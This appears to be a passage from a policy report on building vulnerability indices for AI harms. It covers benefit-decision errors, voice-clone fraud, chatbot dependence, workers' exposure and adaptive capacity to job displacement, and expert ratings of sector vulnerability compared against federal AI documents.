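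No single dataset covers all three. The Census Bureau runs the American Community Survey (ACS), which reaches every county, and the smaller Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP), which records household finances in more detail. The Federal Reserve's Survey of Household Economics and Decisionmaking (SHED) asks adults how they would meet an unexpected expense. The CDC's Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS) collects health data by telephone. US federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) collects fraud reports in its Consumer Sentinel database. The Justice Index, from the National Center for Access to Justice, compares states on access to lawyers. Other candidates are Pew Research Center surveys, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA) list of areas short of clinicians, and figures from the UK's Payment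 Systems Regulator on how much each bank refunds to scam victims.

| Harm | Part of the framework | Candidate indicator | Data source | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated benefit decisions | Exposure | People in programs where software helps decide who gets what | ACS for recipients, federal inventories for systems | Inventories omit state agencies, which run Medicaid and food assistance |
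| | Sensitivity | Share of household income that comes from benefits | SIPP | Too few households for county figures |
| | Adaptive capacity | Legal aid lawyers per low-income resident | Justice Index | State averages hide areas without a lawyer |
| Voice-clone fraud | Exposure | Reports of callers posing as relatives or officials | Consumer Sentinel | Many people never report, and few can tell whether a voice was cloned |
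| | Sensitivity | Ability to meet an unexpected expense from savings | SHED | Nothing on transfer limits or money held in one account |
| | Adaptive capacity | Share of scam losses that a customer's bank refunds | Payment Systems Regulator | UK only, and misses losses nobody reported |
| Chatbot dependence | Exposure | Daily chatbot use | Pew surveys | Relies on memory, with no log of hours |
| | Sensitivity | Loneliness | BRFSS | Adults only, and not every state asks |
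| | Adaptive capacity | Supply of mental health clinicians | HRSA | Ignores waiting times and cost |

For benefit decisions, a useful indicator of exposure would count the decisions that each AI system can change and measure how often it gets them wrong. *Inescapable AI*, a report by the advocacy group TechTonic Justice, uses a broad definition of AI and finds that it helps decide some basic aspect of life for all 92 million Americans with incomes below twice the poverty line. The Nation (2026) reports that AI shapes decisions about the nearly 14 million people who receive disability benefits from the Social Security Administration. These figures show the scale of the issue, but an indicator that is the same for every poor household can't be used to rank them.

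The Arkansas case shows why the means to contest a decision need their own indicator. The state's software used a health questionnaire to set the hours of home care for disabled people, and many lost hours although their health had not changed. The software mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and it miscalculated the hours of more than 19% of beneficiaries. According to Hoffmann, neither the agency nor the vendor found the error, despite continuing complaints, until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the code. One lawsuit can help even people who have no lawyer, and a measure of each person's money and education would miss that protection.

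Personal skills do not always protect people from a system's errors. In 2025 an error in Michigan's benefits system, which is complex but not necessarily AI, led the state to deny Medicaid to Marie Noon, who was eligible. She was a "tech-savvy" former bank manager, yet she needed months to get the mistake reversed and wanted to give up several times (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026, *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*). Most indices would treat her education and work experience as adaptive capacity. They may well have helped her win, but how many months an appeal takes would have been a better guide to what she went through.

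For voice-clone fraud, the index by Mitra and colleagues is the nearest thing to a working model. They used a survey of 4,596 US adults that the research organization NORC conducted in January 2020 for AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans. Each person's score is:

Score = α × individual vulnerability + β × attack severity

The weights α and β add up to one. Individual vulnerability is the average of seven components, including awareness of scams, trust in other people, risky online habits and past encounters with scams. Attack severity is the average of how often scammers contact the person, how much harm they have done and how convincing they are.

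Mitra and colleagues report that their score separates victims from non-victims much better than a score modeled on the CDC's index. Some of that advantage arises because their score includes past scams and the resulting losses, so anyone who has lost money tends to score higher for that reason alone. The proper test would be to calculate scores without that information and see who falls victim the following year. Their score also mixes exposure with vulnerability, and its data predate today's voice-cloning tools. Its questions on trust, risk-taking and knowledge of scams are still worth using, since no census table has similar ones.

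Chatbot dependence is the hardest of the three to measure. Loneliness may lead people to spend hours with a chatbot, but heavy use may also make them lonelier, so a single survey can't separate cause from effect. Analysts need to survey the same people before and after they start using a chatbot heavily. Chatbot companies could supply accurate figures on hours of use, but they know little about a user's friends or finances. Incident reports won't supply the missing data because, as Hoffmann notes, the effects of AI companions on human relationships and of overreliance on AI in education rarely appear as separate incidents.

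### Places, groups, individuals or institutions

Social vulnerability indicators for climate change have been used to assess groups, neighborhoods, regions and countries, according to a New Zealand report from Resilience Challenge (2024). The CDC's index estimates vulnerability for communities, as CDC/ATSDR state in a paper on its validation. Community-level estimates are useful to a county official deciding where to open a flood shelter, but less useful to a bank regulator, because two neighbors can use banks with very different refund policies.

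Area averages also invite the ecological fallacy, the mistake of reading them as facts about individuals. Two invented towns show how badly this can go wrong:

| | Share of residents over 75 | Over-75s who lose money to fraud | Others who lose money to fraud | All residents who lose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easton | 10% | 1% | 2% | 1.9% |
| Weston | 40% | 3% | 4% | 3.6% |

In both towns, old people lose money to fraud less often than everyone else. A map of the towns suggests the opposite because Weston has more old people and more fraud than the other town. Perhaps Weston's main bank doesn't hold suspicious payments, which puts all of its customers at greater risk. If so, an agency should contact the bank, but one that relied on the map would send leaflets to pensioners instead.

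Data on individuals let the analyst link a person's circumstances to that person's losses, which avoids this mistake. The drawback is sample size. The AARP survey averages 90 people per state, counting the District of Columbia, with far fewer in the smallest states. Mitra and colleagues found high average scores in Alaska, Rhode Island and Nevada, but the margins of error are too wide to tell whether people there are really more vulnerable. A bank could also use scores for named individuals to refuse customers, and a thief could use them to find victims.

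Data on individuals can also produce the opposite error, because an analyst who adds up personal scores may overlook protection that belongs to the community, such as the lawsuit in Arkansas. Data on groups can mislead too, because members may share little beyond the trait that defines the group. Occupations are a partial exception, and economists have scored their exposure to AI, but people in the same job can have very different savings.

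For many AI harms, institutions are the most informative unit to measure. A bank sets the transfer limit, a state agency buys the benefits software, and a school decides which chatbot its pupils use. Each institution's policies affect thousands of people, and a regulator can change those policies. The measurements have to be of individual institutions, though. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compares whole sectors, such as health care, and a rating at that level doesn't distinguish a hospital with good backups from one without any.

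An analyst can combine these units. For automated benefit decisions, exposure depends on the agency, sensitivity on the household, and adaptive capacity partly on the local legal aid office. An analyst could record all three for each household in a survey and average them by district only at the end. This would still produce a map, and the household records would show who was exposed to what.

### When race, age or disability stands in for the cause

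Indices use demographic figures largely because they are cheap, published regularly and available for almost every neighborhood. But these figures identify a group, not what harms it. *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame* (Vethman, Smit and colleagues, 2025) discusses the researcher Youjin Kong's argument that work on fair algorithms has the same weakness, because concentrating on race and gender as attributes diverts attention from racism and sexism. Kong adds that the attributes themselves give researchers no basis for choosing which subgroups to compare, so the choice becomes arbitrary.

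In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, exposed in 2019, the authorities wrongly targeted 26,000 families for fraud with the help of an algorithmic system, and families with dual nationality were hit disproportionately. An index that included the share of dual nationals would have located many of the victims, but it would have presented their nationality as a weakness when the fault lay in how the state chose whom to investigate. A better indicator would describe the hazard itself, by recording whether a fraud system treats a second nationality, or something closely tied to it, as a warning sign.

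The same reasoning applies to facial recognition. Vethman and colleagues cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's finding that image recognition systems made far more errors on women with darker skin. If an analyst uses race as a proxy for those errors, the score will stay the same after a developer fixes them. Measured error rates for each group would show the improvement. Vethman and colleagues also ask whether a Black woman whom the police have racially profiled would care about equal error rates if she had little chance to contest a mistake. Her chance to contest it is adaptive capacity, which needs a separate indicator.

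Age is a weak stand-in for vulnerability to scams. In the index by Mitra and colleagues, people over 65 have the lowest average vulnerability score of any age group, 2.63, and people aged 18 to 24 have the highest, 4.14. The CDC's index, which was designed for disasters, treats older people as more vulnerable. Part of the gap between age groups may reflect how much time young people spend online, which is exposure rather than vulnerability, and the score doesn't measure how much a victim can afford to lose. The result is still a good reason to test the CDC's assumption about age before applying it to fraud.

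In Arkansas, disability determined who was in the program, and so who was exposed, while the harm from each lost hour of care depended on how much daily care a person needed. A census table counts both a wheelchair user who lives independently and a man who can't get out of bed without help as disabled, but a cut in care hours threatens only the man who needs help. Hours of care needed would be a better indicator than disability status, though few public datasets record them for small areas.

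Any check on who bears the harm should include demographic data, even if the score leaves it out. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica found that COMPAS, software US courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly labeled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. Its reporters couldn't have found this without data on race.

Where nobody has measured the cause of vulnerability, an analyst may have to use a proxy in the score. The analyst should then say what the proxy stands for, show that the link holds for the harm in question, and replace it when better data arrive. For instance, the share of residents with limited English might stand for difficulty in appealing a decision. If a state starts sending decisions in Spanish, that link weakens for its Spanish speakers, and the analyst should adjust the indicator.

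### What rural communities lose when data omit them

Rural patients may face health AI that makes more mistakes about them, while also having less adaptive capacity. *Rural Proofing Artificial Intelligence* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), a memo that concentrates on Kansas, defines rural invisibility in health AI as the underrepresentation of rural communities in data, design, validation and governance. It lists the conditions that a system can miss, including long distances, poor transport, gaps in services and small datasets. It also notes that rural health systems have fewer providers and less backup when something goes wrong.

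Even a developer who tests carefully can miss a high error rate in a small population. Suppose a hospital group tests a tool on 10,000 patients, of whom 200 live in rural areas. The tool errs on 5% of the urban patients and 20% of the rural ones. Its overall error rate is 5.3%, barely above the urban rate, so testers will notice that it fails rural patients four times as often only if they look at those 200 separately. If the hospital group had tested only 20 rural patients, it would expect four errors, too few to estimate the rural error rate reliably.

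A vulnerability index can contain the same sort of mistake. Alaska's scores are doubtful in two different indices because the data are sparse. In the 2003 SoVI, zeros substituted for missing data probably made some Alaskan counties look too safe. In the scam index by Mitra and colleagues, Alaska has one of the higher average scores, but it had so few respondents that the score may be due to chance. An agency that used the first kind of score to distribute money could shortchange rural places, and one that used the second might send money without good reason.

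Missing data can also hide a community's strengths. The Federation of American Scientists describes strong social ties, local knowledge and community leadership in rural areas, none of which appear in standard census tables. A neighbor who drives a patient to the clinic, or who recognizes a scam because the same caller tried it on her last week, adds to a community's adaptive capacity. An index that omits this information may overstate the vulnerability of a close-knit farming town and lead planners to offer a website when residents would rather get help at the library.

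The federation's remedy is *rural proofing*, which means checking how a policy or system would work in rural conditions before adopting it. It wants Kansas to require this before agencies adopt or expand high-impact AI tools, and to consult residents regularly through local partners they trust. For an index, the equivalent would be to survey more rural households than their share of the population warrants, pool several years of answers where numbers are small, and print the margin of error beside each score. The extra interviews cost money, especially where houses are far apart, but without them an analyst looking at the map can't distinguish a safe county from one where nobody was surveyed.

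## Measuring workers' exposure and capacity to adapt

Researchers have probably developed the index method further for job loss than for any other AI harm. Economists have national data on almost every occupation, and they have scored how much of each occupation's work AI could do and how well its workers would cope with losing their jobs. Researchers can also make a first comparison between these scores and actual employment figures through late 2026.

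### From tasks to an exposure score

Many exposure scores start from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks and skills in each occupation. In 2024 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published a widely used set. They rated each task by whether a language model of GPT-4's generation could halve the time it takes a worker, with no loss of quality. They labeled a task E1 if the model alone could do this, and E2 if it would need extra software built around the model. Later researchers often combine the ratings like this:

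Exposure = (E1 tasks + 0.5 × E2 tasks) / all tasks

On this measure, interpreters and translators score 82% and most secretaries 59%. The half weight reflects doubt about whether anyone would build the extra software. Companies have since built a lot of it, and the models have improved, so the scores probably understate what AI can do now.

The scores also don't distinguish a clerk whose employer has never bought an AI system from one who works with AI all day. Across occupations, though, they follow actual use fairly well. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) cites an estimated correlation of about 0.67 between occupations' exposure scores and their adoption of AI.

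Using AI in a job doesn't necessarily eliminate it, since an employer can use AI to get more out of the same staff. Manning and Aguirre therefore treat exposure as a sign that work may change, not as a forecast of layoffs. Two people who lose the same job can also fare very differently afterward.

### The adaptive capacity index

Manning and Aguirre's paper, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), scores how well workers in 356 occupations, covering 95.9% of the US workforce, could cope with losing their jobs. The index has four components, each chosen because earlier studies linked it to how people fare after a job loss.

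| Component | Measure | Evidence for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | Median net liquid wealth, which leaves out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracts unsecured debt | People with savings can search longer before accepting a job |
| Transferable skills | Similarity to the skills that other occupations need | A 10-point rise in transferability goes with earnings losses 1% to 4% smaller |
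| Local job market | Workers per square mile where the occupation's workers are | Displaced Swedes in sparse areas lost substantially more earnings |
| Age | Share of workers aged 55 or over | Displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find work than those aged 35 to 44 |

Savings and density enter the index as logarithms, so that a rise from $3,000 to $6,000 counts as much as one from $30,000 to $60,000. Transferability takes more work. Manning and Aguirre compare an occupation's skill profile with that of every other occupation, which gives a similarity close to 1 when the two rely on much the same skills. They then average the similarities, giving more weight to occupations that employ many people or that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to grow by 2034:

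Transferability = Σ [jobs × similarity × (1 + growth)] / Σ [jobs × (1 + growth)]

Manning and Aguirre then cap extreme values at the 1st and 99th percentiles and convert each component to a z-score, as in SoVI. They reverse the sign for age, average the four z-scores with equal weights, and turn the average into a percentile rank, as the CDC does. An occupation with a score of 0.75 has more adaptive capacity than the occupations of 75% of workers.

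They call an occupation vulnerable if it combines high exposure with low adaptive capacity. In the terms used so far, that is closer to risk, because it includes exposure. But they report the two scores separately, so readers can use the capacity score alone.

### Two occupations compared

Two invented occupations, records clerks and market analysts, have 20 tasks each. The clerks have eight E1 tasks and eight E2 tasks. With each E2 task counted as half, their exposure is (8 + 4) / 20, or 60%. The analysts have six E1 tasks and twelve E2 tasks, which also gives 60%. If E2 tasks counted in full, the clerks would score 80% and the analysts 90%.

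| Component | Records clerks | Market analysts | Mean of all workers | Standard deviation | Clerks' z-score | Analysts' z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log of median savings | 8.0 ($3,000) | 11.0 ($60,000) | 9.2 | 1.2 | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| Transferability | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.05 | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| Log of job density | 4.8 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 0.4 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Aged 55 or over (sign reversed) | 30% | 30% | 23% | 7 points | −1.0 | −1.0 |

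The clerks average −0.83 and the analysts 0.53. Suppose 7% of American workers are in occupations with a lower average than the clerks', and 83% are in occupations with a lower average than the analysts'. The clerks' adaptive capacity score is then 0.07 and the analysts' is 0.83. An exposure score alone would have ranked the two occupations equally.

The clerks' transferability figure is already below average, but it could still be too high, because the jobs most like theirs are other office jobs, and AI can do much of that work too. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the general problem in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a companion report for the Brookings Institution. Their evidence comes mostly from local job losses that left related occupations intact, so the index may be much less informative if AI affects a whole cluster of occupations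 at once. Multiplying each destination occupation's weight by one minus its exposure score would partly correct for this.

### Who has high exposure and low capacity

Manning and Aguirre found a positive correlation of 0.50 between exposure and adaptive capacity. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity. That group would number about 9.3 million if exposure and capacity were unrelated.

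| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (not legal, medical or executive) | 59% | 0.14 | 1.7 million |
| Office clerks | 50% | 0.22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 0.23 | 831,000 |
| Insurance sales agents | 53% | 0.24 | 469,000 |
| Receptionists | 58% | 0.30 | 965,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 0.97 | 79,000 |
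| Marketing managers | 60% | 1.00 | 385,000 |

About 86% of the 6.1 million are women, according to the Brookings report. They all work in ten occupations, and more than two thirds are office clerks or secretaries. About 156,000 are government interviewers who decide whether people qualify for benefits, so software that automates those decisions could harm both the interviewers and the applicants.

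The total depends heavily on the cutoff. Raising it from the 25th to the 30th percentile would bring in receptionists and three smaller occupations, adding 1.3 million people. Manning and colleagues say that the link between exposure and capacity holds under many ways of building the index, but that results for individual occupations are more sensitive to how it is built.

Occupation averages also hide a lot of variation. The Brookings report contrasts a 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco who has worked across several industries with a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small company in a smaller market. Both get the same high score. If even a quarter of the 26.5 million workers in the better-placed occupations had few savings and narrow skills, they would outnumber the 6.1 million. The index is reasonable for choosing which occupations to survey first, but it is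 a poor basis for deciding which individuals get help.

### Where exposed workers live

Maps of exposed workers look very different once they include the capacity to adapt. Muro, Jones and Methkupally (2026), in *The political geography of AI exposure*, scored US counties on exposure alone. They scored occupations using data on how people use Anthropic's Claude model, giving uses that automate a task twice the weight of uses in which a person works with the model. They then averaged these scores for each county according to its mix of jobs. New York County, San Francisco, Santa Clara County in California and King County around Seattle are among the highly exposed counties. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, which Muro and colleagues attribute to the kinds of jobs there.

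Manning and Aguirre mapped the share of workers in occupations with both high exposure to AI and low capacity to adapt. Technology hubs are below the national average of 3.9%, with 2.9% in San Jose, in Santa Clara County, and 3.1% in Seattle. The highest shares are in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerical workers. Nevada ranks last among the states on Muro and colleagues' exposure measure, yet its capital, Carson City, has one of the higher shares on Manning and Aguirre's map. The two maps use different exposure scores, which may explain some of the contrast. Even so, an agency that ranked places by exposure alone could easily send retraining money to Silicon Valley.

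The second map doesn't narrow the search much by location. The shares run from 2.4% to 6.9%, but 90% of areas fall between 3.1% and 5.2%. This is partly because the map reflects only each area's mix of occupations. A secretary in Laramie gets the national score for secretaries, including a job-density figure that averages in secretaries in Chicago and New York. If the data included local wages, savings and vacancies, small towns would probably look worse.

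### Black workers in the rural South

The map covers 927 metropolitan and smaller urban areas but leaves out the most rural counties, where some of the greatest concern lies. Brown's *AI Boom Threatens Black Rural Workers* (2026), a news report in the Washington Informer, covered a study of the risk that AI growth in the South will displace Black workers. The study, *Opportunities and Challenges of AI for Black Workers in the Rural South* (2026) by the Joint Center, a think tank on Black communities, found Black workers overrepresented in 17 of the 30 occupations most vulnerable to automation, in fields such as manufacturing, food service and security. It puts their share at 13.7%, compared with 12.3% of the general population.

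That gap is small, and it concerns Black workers in general rather than rural ones. The rural evidence comes from interviews, mainly in Alabama. According to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Report Examines the Future of Artificial Intelligence for the Black Rural Workforce* (2026), the interviewees were professionals at nonprofits in education, workforce development and technology. They described curiosity about AI, and worry about the environment and about developers buying land that Black families have held for generations. The interviews are useful evidence of what people close to these communities expect, but they can't establish how many jobs AI has taken or will take.

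These jobs are also mostly different from those in the 6.1 million. Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* notes that earlier automation mainly disrupted less-educated, lower-wage workers, whereas language models affect office work more. A machine operator in rural Alabama might have few savings, narrow skills and no other large employer nearby, and still not count as vulnerable because the job's exposure score is low. If robots improve, that score could rise quickly while the operator's capacity to adapt stays the same. Capacity scores are therefore worth examining for every occupation, not only for those that today's AI can affect.

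Forecasts that cover more kinds of work also show a racial gap. The consulting firm McKinsey projects that Black and Latino workers will be about 20% more likely than White workers to need a new career by 2035, and that fewer of them have a clear path out of their current jobs (Gioino 2026, *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers*).

### What has happened to jobs so far

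High exposure to AI has not led to mass layoffs so far. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That equals about 0.6% of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter. October's figure was 1,200, compared with an average of about 5,000 a month over the whole period.

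Such counts are weak evidence in either direction. A company can blame AI for cuts it wanted to make anyway, or replace people with AI without saying so. CFi.CN's *高盛AI报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Goldman figures, adds that companies have recently cited AI less often and market conditions more. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports Goldman's estimate that data center construction employs 319,000 more people than its earlier trend would imply. Those jobs don't help a laid-off marketing assistant who lacks construction skills.

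Payroll records don't depend on what companies choose to announce. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes a 2025 study in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP. They found that employment fell more for young workers in highly exposed occupations, but not in less exposed ones. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, by August 2026, Stanford's Digital Economy Lab estimated employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations to be about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been.

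This pattern supports the exposure scores but shows a gap in the capacity index, which counts only workers aged 55 and over as less able to adapt. The index covers only what happens after workers lose a job, so it misses the harm to graduates whom nobody hires. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that early setbacks can compound over a career, and they tested versions of the index that include workers under 25.

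Among people who lose their jobs, age seems to matter in the way the index assumes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reported Goldman's findings that workers aged 35 and over are affected most and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. This only partially supports the index, because Goldman's age group starts 20 years younger than the index's.

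Goldman sees the clearest weakness in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry. Some of the occupations that Manning and Aguirre rate as best able to adapt, including marketing managers and web developers, are in or close to these fields. Both findings can be true because the index estimates how much losing a job would hurt a worker, not how likely the worker is to lose it. A direct test of the index would follow people who lost jobs in high-scoring and low-scoring occupations and compare how long they searched for work and what they earned afterwards.

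Goldman projects that AI could displace one in 11 workers, and its economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically waited for downturns to make automation layoffs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The bank expects little hiring and little firing through 2027, with larger effects later (Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*). Low layoffs among secretaries in 2026 are therefore little reassurance, because larger layoffs may come in a recession, when secretaries would most need savings and other employers.

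### When exposure raises wages

AI can make workers more valuable instead of replacing them. Manning and Aguirre describe three effects: AI takes over some tasks, makes production cheaper, which may increase demand, and creates new tasks for people. Which effect outweighs the others depends partly on how much more customers buy when prices fall.

Two occupations could have the same exposure score even if AI reduces employment in one and increases it in the other. Suppose AI lets an insurer's clerks process each claim in half the time. The number of claims depends mostly on how many accidents happen, so the insurer needs about half as many clerks. If AI lets developers write a program in half the time, cheaper software may lead customers to order three times as much. Their employer then needs 50% more developers and may have to pay more to attract them. Muro and colleagues cite evidence that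 AI adoption generates jobs and attracts educated workers, though places that were already growing may adopt AI sooner.

The capacity index applies only if someone loses a job. A raise for the developers who stay doesn't help a developer who is laid off, and that person's savings and skills matter as much as before. This answers the objection to the capacity score, but not to the count of 6.1 million, which also depends on exposure. If AI turned out to increase demand for medical secretaries, the count would wrongly include 831,000 people.

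Muro and colleagues' method partly addresses the problem by giving automation twice the weight of collaborative use. But collaborative use still raises the score, so an occupation whose workers use AI only to do better work looks somewhat at risk. For an index of harm, it would make more sense to leave out collaborative use and check each occupation's wages and hiring every year. Medical secretaries could then come off the list if their pay and numbers kept rising.

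## Measuring the vulnerability of institutions and sectors

Institutions can be vulnerable to AI too. Criminals may use AI to break into a hospital's network, or a tool that its doctors rely on may start making mistakes. Economists could score occupations using national data on savings, skills and age, but comparable data on institutions are harder to assemble. The main attempt to cover the whole economy relies on expert opinion and rates sectors rather than individual institutions.

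### A panel of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used a *Delphi study*, in which experts give anonymous ratings over several rounds and may revise them after seeing the others' answers and reasons. The team, from MIT and the University of Queensland, ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

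The study covered 24 risks, from fraud and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. For each risk, experts rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors and seven kinds of actor on a scale from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). The actors were developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialized AI, deployers who build AI into their services, infrastructure providers, governance actors such as regulators, users, and *affected stakeholders*. Affected stakeholders are people whom AI decisions affect indirectly, such as someone whose benefits depend on a state's software.

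Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. To qualify, they needed at least two years' work on AI or its risks, or three substantial publications. They did not need experience working in a hospital or a bank. The panel therefore knew mainly about the hazard, and its ratings of health care are largely an outsider's view.

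The panel may also be more worried than experts in general. Some members nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. For 18 of the 24 risks, the panel put the chance of catastrophic harm (for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion) by 2030 at 10% or more if governments and companies take no new precautions. If this pessimism raised every vulnerability rating by the same amount, the sectors would stay in the same order, except where the maximum rating of 5 limited the increase.

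### Who received the highest ratings

The table gives median ratings. The figures for finance and public administration come from a later analysis of the same survey.

| Actor or sector | Median vulnerability rating |
|---|---|
| Users and affected stakeholders | 4 to 5 for nearly all 24 risks |
| Developers of general-purpose or specialized AI | Typically 3 to 4 |
| Infrastructure providers | 2 for most risks |
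| Finance and insurance | 5 for 17 of the 24 risks |
| Information (publishing, broadcasting, telecoms, data processing) | 4 to 5 for disinformation and loss of privacy |
| National security | 4 to 5 for dangerous AI capabilities, and for weapons and cyberattacks |
| Health care and social assistance | 4 for loss of privacy, discrimination and overreliance on AI |
| Public administration | Above 4 for only three risks |
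| Accommodation, food and other services | Mostly 2 to 3 |

The experts rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors overall. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release, adds health care and education to the sectors the experts considered especially exposed. Infrastructure providers, which supply computing power and data, had higher ratings for a few risks, including environmental harm and cyberattacks.

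Finance shows the limits of a five-point scale. If 17 risks are all rated 5, a bank regulator can't use the ratings to decide which to tackle first. A rating of 5 also couldn't rise in a later survey, even if the danger to banks had doubled.

Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree on who is highly vulnerable but differ about the middle of the scale. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the combinations of actor and risk with a median rating of 5, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3.

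Some of that difference may be an arithmetic effect of the consensus rule. Consensus required 90% of ratings to fall within one point of the median and a minimum share to fall exactly on it, set at 60% in the main text and 50% in a supplement. When the median is 5, the top of the scale, at least half the experts must have chosen 5, so the 50% condition is automatically met or very nearly met. This isn't guaranteed when the median is 3. If experts split evenly among 2, 3 and 4, every rating is within one point of the median, but only a third are on it, so there is no consensus. The 90% condition partly offsets this, because three answers lie within a point of 3 and only two within a point of 5.

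Agreement among the experts doesn't mean their ratings are accurate. They saw one another's ratings between rounds, and the survey filled in their own previous answers, so some may have left a number unchanged by default. The ratings also predate the jump in AI's hacking abilities during 2026. Saeri and colleagues regard most disagreement about vulnerability as factual, which means better data could settle it.

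### What the ratings leave out

Saeri and colleagues defined vulnerability as exposure and sensitivity, and counted dependence on AI as part of exposure. Unlike the definition used so far, theirs includes exposure and leaves out adaptive capacity.

The difference between exposure to AI and the ability to cope when it fails matters most at the two ends of the ranking. Hotels and restaurants have low ratings partly because they use little AI. A small hotel that hands its bookings to an AI agent next month will become more exposed, and its low rating is no evidence that it could cope if the agent failed. A large bank has a high rating because it uses AI in much of its business, but it may also have a fraud team, cash reserves and overnight staff to help it cope with a failure.

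The experts' comments suggest that they didn't all apply the definition in the same way, and that some ratings include a component that others leave out. One expert objected to rating users as highly vulnerable to attacks on AI systems, arguing that developers and deployers are the ones exposed, even if users suffer in the end. Another raised the rating for schools from minimally to highly vulnerable to risks from interacting AI agents, partly because many schools lack the IT resources to respond well to incidents, which is a matter of adaptive capacity.

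Several sectors also combine very different institutions. Public administration includes courts, police departments, state agencies and city councils. "Accommodation, food and other services" includes religious and civic organizations, and one expert argued for a higher rating for that reason, citing a 2022 cyberattack on the International Committee of the Red Cross that compromised personal data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people. The median for the whole sector, however, mostly reflects how experts picture hotels and restaurants.

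It is also unclear whose harm a sector's rating measures. One expert pointed out that a bank may be highly vulnerable to biased AI, but a person it denies a loan is extremely vulnerable. A rating of 5 for finance could refer to fines and lost business, customers' losses, or both.

The study came closest to measuring adaptive capacity when experts rated how responsible each actor was for addressing each risk. They considered the actor's obligation to act, its causal influence, and its capability, meaning the skills and resources to deal with the risk. Governance actors and developers of general-purpose AI had median ratings of 4 to 5 for most risks. Affected stakeholders had 2 to 3, although they were among the most vulnerable. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that the actors best placed to reduce AI risks are not the ones most likely to suffer from them. This difference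 is relevant to who should pay for protection.

Experts gave one rating for all three components of that score, so capability can't be separated from the other two. Some also disagreed about what responsibility meant. One rated regulators as only minimally responsible for AI fraud, reasoning that a judge isn't responsible for the crimes that come to court. Experts rated responsibility only for actors, so the study has no equivalent figure for hospitals or schools.

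### Comparing the ratings with federal documents

Laws and official guidance can add to adaptive capacity. In *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, Ho Ting Hung and colleagues compared the panel's sector ratings with 684 US federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026. The documents include proposals as well as enacted laws.

An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the documents by the sectors and risks they cover and by how much detail they give. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, researchers chose this model after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents. Six documents are a small sample for testing a model used to classify hundreds.

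To compare ratings with documents, Hung and colleagues convert both to a scale from 0 to 1:

Normalized rating = (rating − 1) / 4

Sector share = documents mentioning both the risk and the sector / documents mentioning the risk

Gap = normalized rating − sector share

For finance and fraud, the median rating of 5 becomes (5 − 1) / 4 = 1.0. Of the 160 documents that mention fraud, 20% (about 32) also mention finance. The gap is 1.0 − 0.20 = 0.80. The 20% is somewhat uncertain because an appendix swaps the definitions of fraud and cyberattacks. If the model used the swapped definitions, the figure would describe documents about cyberattacks and weapons instead.

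The size of the gap depends on how expert opinion is weighed against document counts. If the experts' median had been 4, the gap would have been 0.55. The same reduction would require another 40 of the 160 documents to mention finance, but nothing in the data shows that one point of expert opinion is equivalent to 40 documents. A gap of zero would require every federal document on fraud to mention banks, which would be pointless in a bill about fake political videos, for example. Hung and colleagues advise reading the scores only as a ranking of sectors.

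A document may mention a sector in one sentence, so they also calculated a version that includes depth:

Gap with depth = normalized rating − √(sector share × adjusted depth)

Adjusted depth = 0.1 + 0.9 × depth

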